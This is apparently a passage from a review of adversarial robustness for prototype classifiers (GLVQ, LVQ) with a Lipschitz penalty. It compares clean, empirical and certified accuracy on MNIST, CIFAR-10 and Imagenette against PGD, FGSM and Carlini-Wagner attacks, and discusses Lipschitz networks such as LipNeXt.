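The main experiments use λ = 10 and a target of L = 0.032. The penalty needs one extra forward pass per batch, which takes much less compute than adversarial training. The networks are small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The Imagenette images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

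Khalid and colleagues report no certified accuracy. They describe the robustness as empirical because the trained networks do not meet the target stretch. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated the target. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target.

The largest stretch must be much larger than this average, since random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. For small changes, the CIFAR-10 network acts like a linear map from 3,072 inputs to 64 features, so at most 64 independent input directions affect the features. The typical stretch under random noise is about 1/7 of the largest if the network stretches all 64 directions equally, and about 1/55 if a single direction dominates. An average of 0.081 therefore suggests a largest local stretch between 0.6 and 4.5.

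A low stretch is also not enough by itself, because the network could satisfy the penalty just by shrinking its features. Inferring anything about the input radius from the stretch ratios would also require feature margins on the same scale.

The clean accuracies, in per cent, show what the penalty cost:

| Classifier | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
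| Linear | Yes | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| GLVQ | No | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| GLVQ | Yes | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

Enforcing the target more strictly reduced clean accuracy far more. When Khalid and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 100, the share of Imagenette pairs violating the target fell from 98% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 76% to 31%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 78% to 67%, and 40% of pairs still violated the target.

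The robustness results are best on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while every model without the penalty was close to zero. The penalty also raised the average ℓ2 perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed against GLVQ from 1.57 to 2.93. This is larger than the average radius of 1.99 for Voráček and Hein's prototypes, but that radius is exact, while a better attack could lower the 2.93. Adversarial training is still well ahead under ℓ∞ attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy at a larger budget of 0.3.

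On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of 0.194 against GLVQ both with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the average rose from 0.387 without the penalty to 0.414 with it, an increase within one standard deviation. The choice of classifier often mattered more than the penalty. GLVQ withstood FGSM better than a linear classifier on the same ordinary features, but PGD and FGSM maximised different losses for the two classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

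The attack on GLVQ sensibly used the GLVQ loss as its objective. This loss changes sign exactly at the decision boundary, so raising it far enough always changes the prediction, whereas increasing the distance from the correct centre may not. But the attack ran PGD from only one starting point per image, and Khalid and colleagues leave AutoAttack to future work.

They also report a mistake that other evaluators could easily make. In preliminary experiments with L = 1, the attack maximised the full training loss, including the penalty. The penalty counteracted the attack and made the models look much more robust than they were. An earlier conference paper, Khalid and Paaßen (2026), *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, used L = 1 and tested only against FGSM. It found that GLVQ with the penalty consistently did best on all three datasets. The November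 paper does not say whether the mistake affected those results, but it finds that the penalty has almost no effect at targets above about 0.7, so the penalty would probably help little at L = 1.

### Small images and small radii

Most of these guarantees are for MNIST, and the budgets are modest even there. An ℓ2 budget of 1.58 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by 0.056, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of 0.3 per pixel. Under that ℓ∞ budget, certified networks have higher certified accuracy than prototypes. Voráček and Hein list about 93% for the best networks, 80.8% for GLVQ and 78.7% for their own ℓ∞ prototypes.

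On CIFAR-10, prototypes in pixel space lose too much clean accuracy to compete. The table shows accuracies in per cent, converted from the error rates that Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann report. Interval bound propagation is a network training method that tracks the range each activation can take under attack.

| Classifier | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40.7 | 20.4 |
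| Network, interval bound propagation | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 49.5 | 32.0 |
| Tangent LVQ | ℓ2 0.14 | 59.5 | 44.0 |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 0.14 | about 82 | about 73 |

Both ℓ∞ results are far below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, although the accuracy of those networks is measured rather than proven.

Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so adding prototypes is unlikely to close the gap. Prototypes for large images also require many parameters. Saralajew and colleagues calculated in 2024 that an LVQ model for ImageNet with one prototype per class would have 150 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50.

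Networks that cannot stretch distances have scaled much further. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds one from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and other operations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network has between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improves certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 budget of 1. If a GLVQ classifier used features from such a network, L would be 1 by construction and (d₋ − d₊)/2 would be a certified radius in pixel space. Training would still have to produce large enough margins without stretching any distance.
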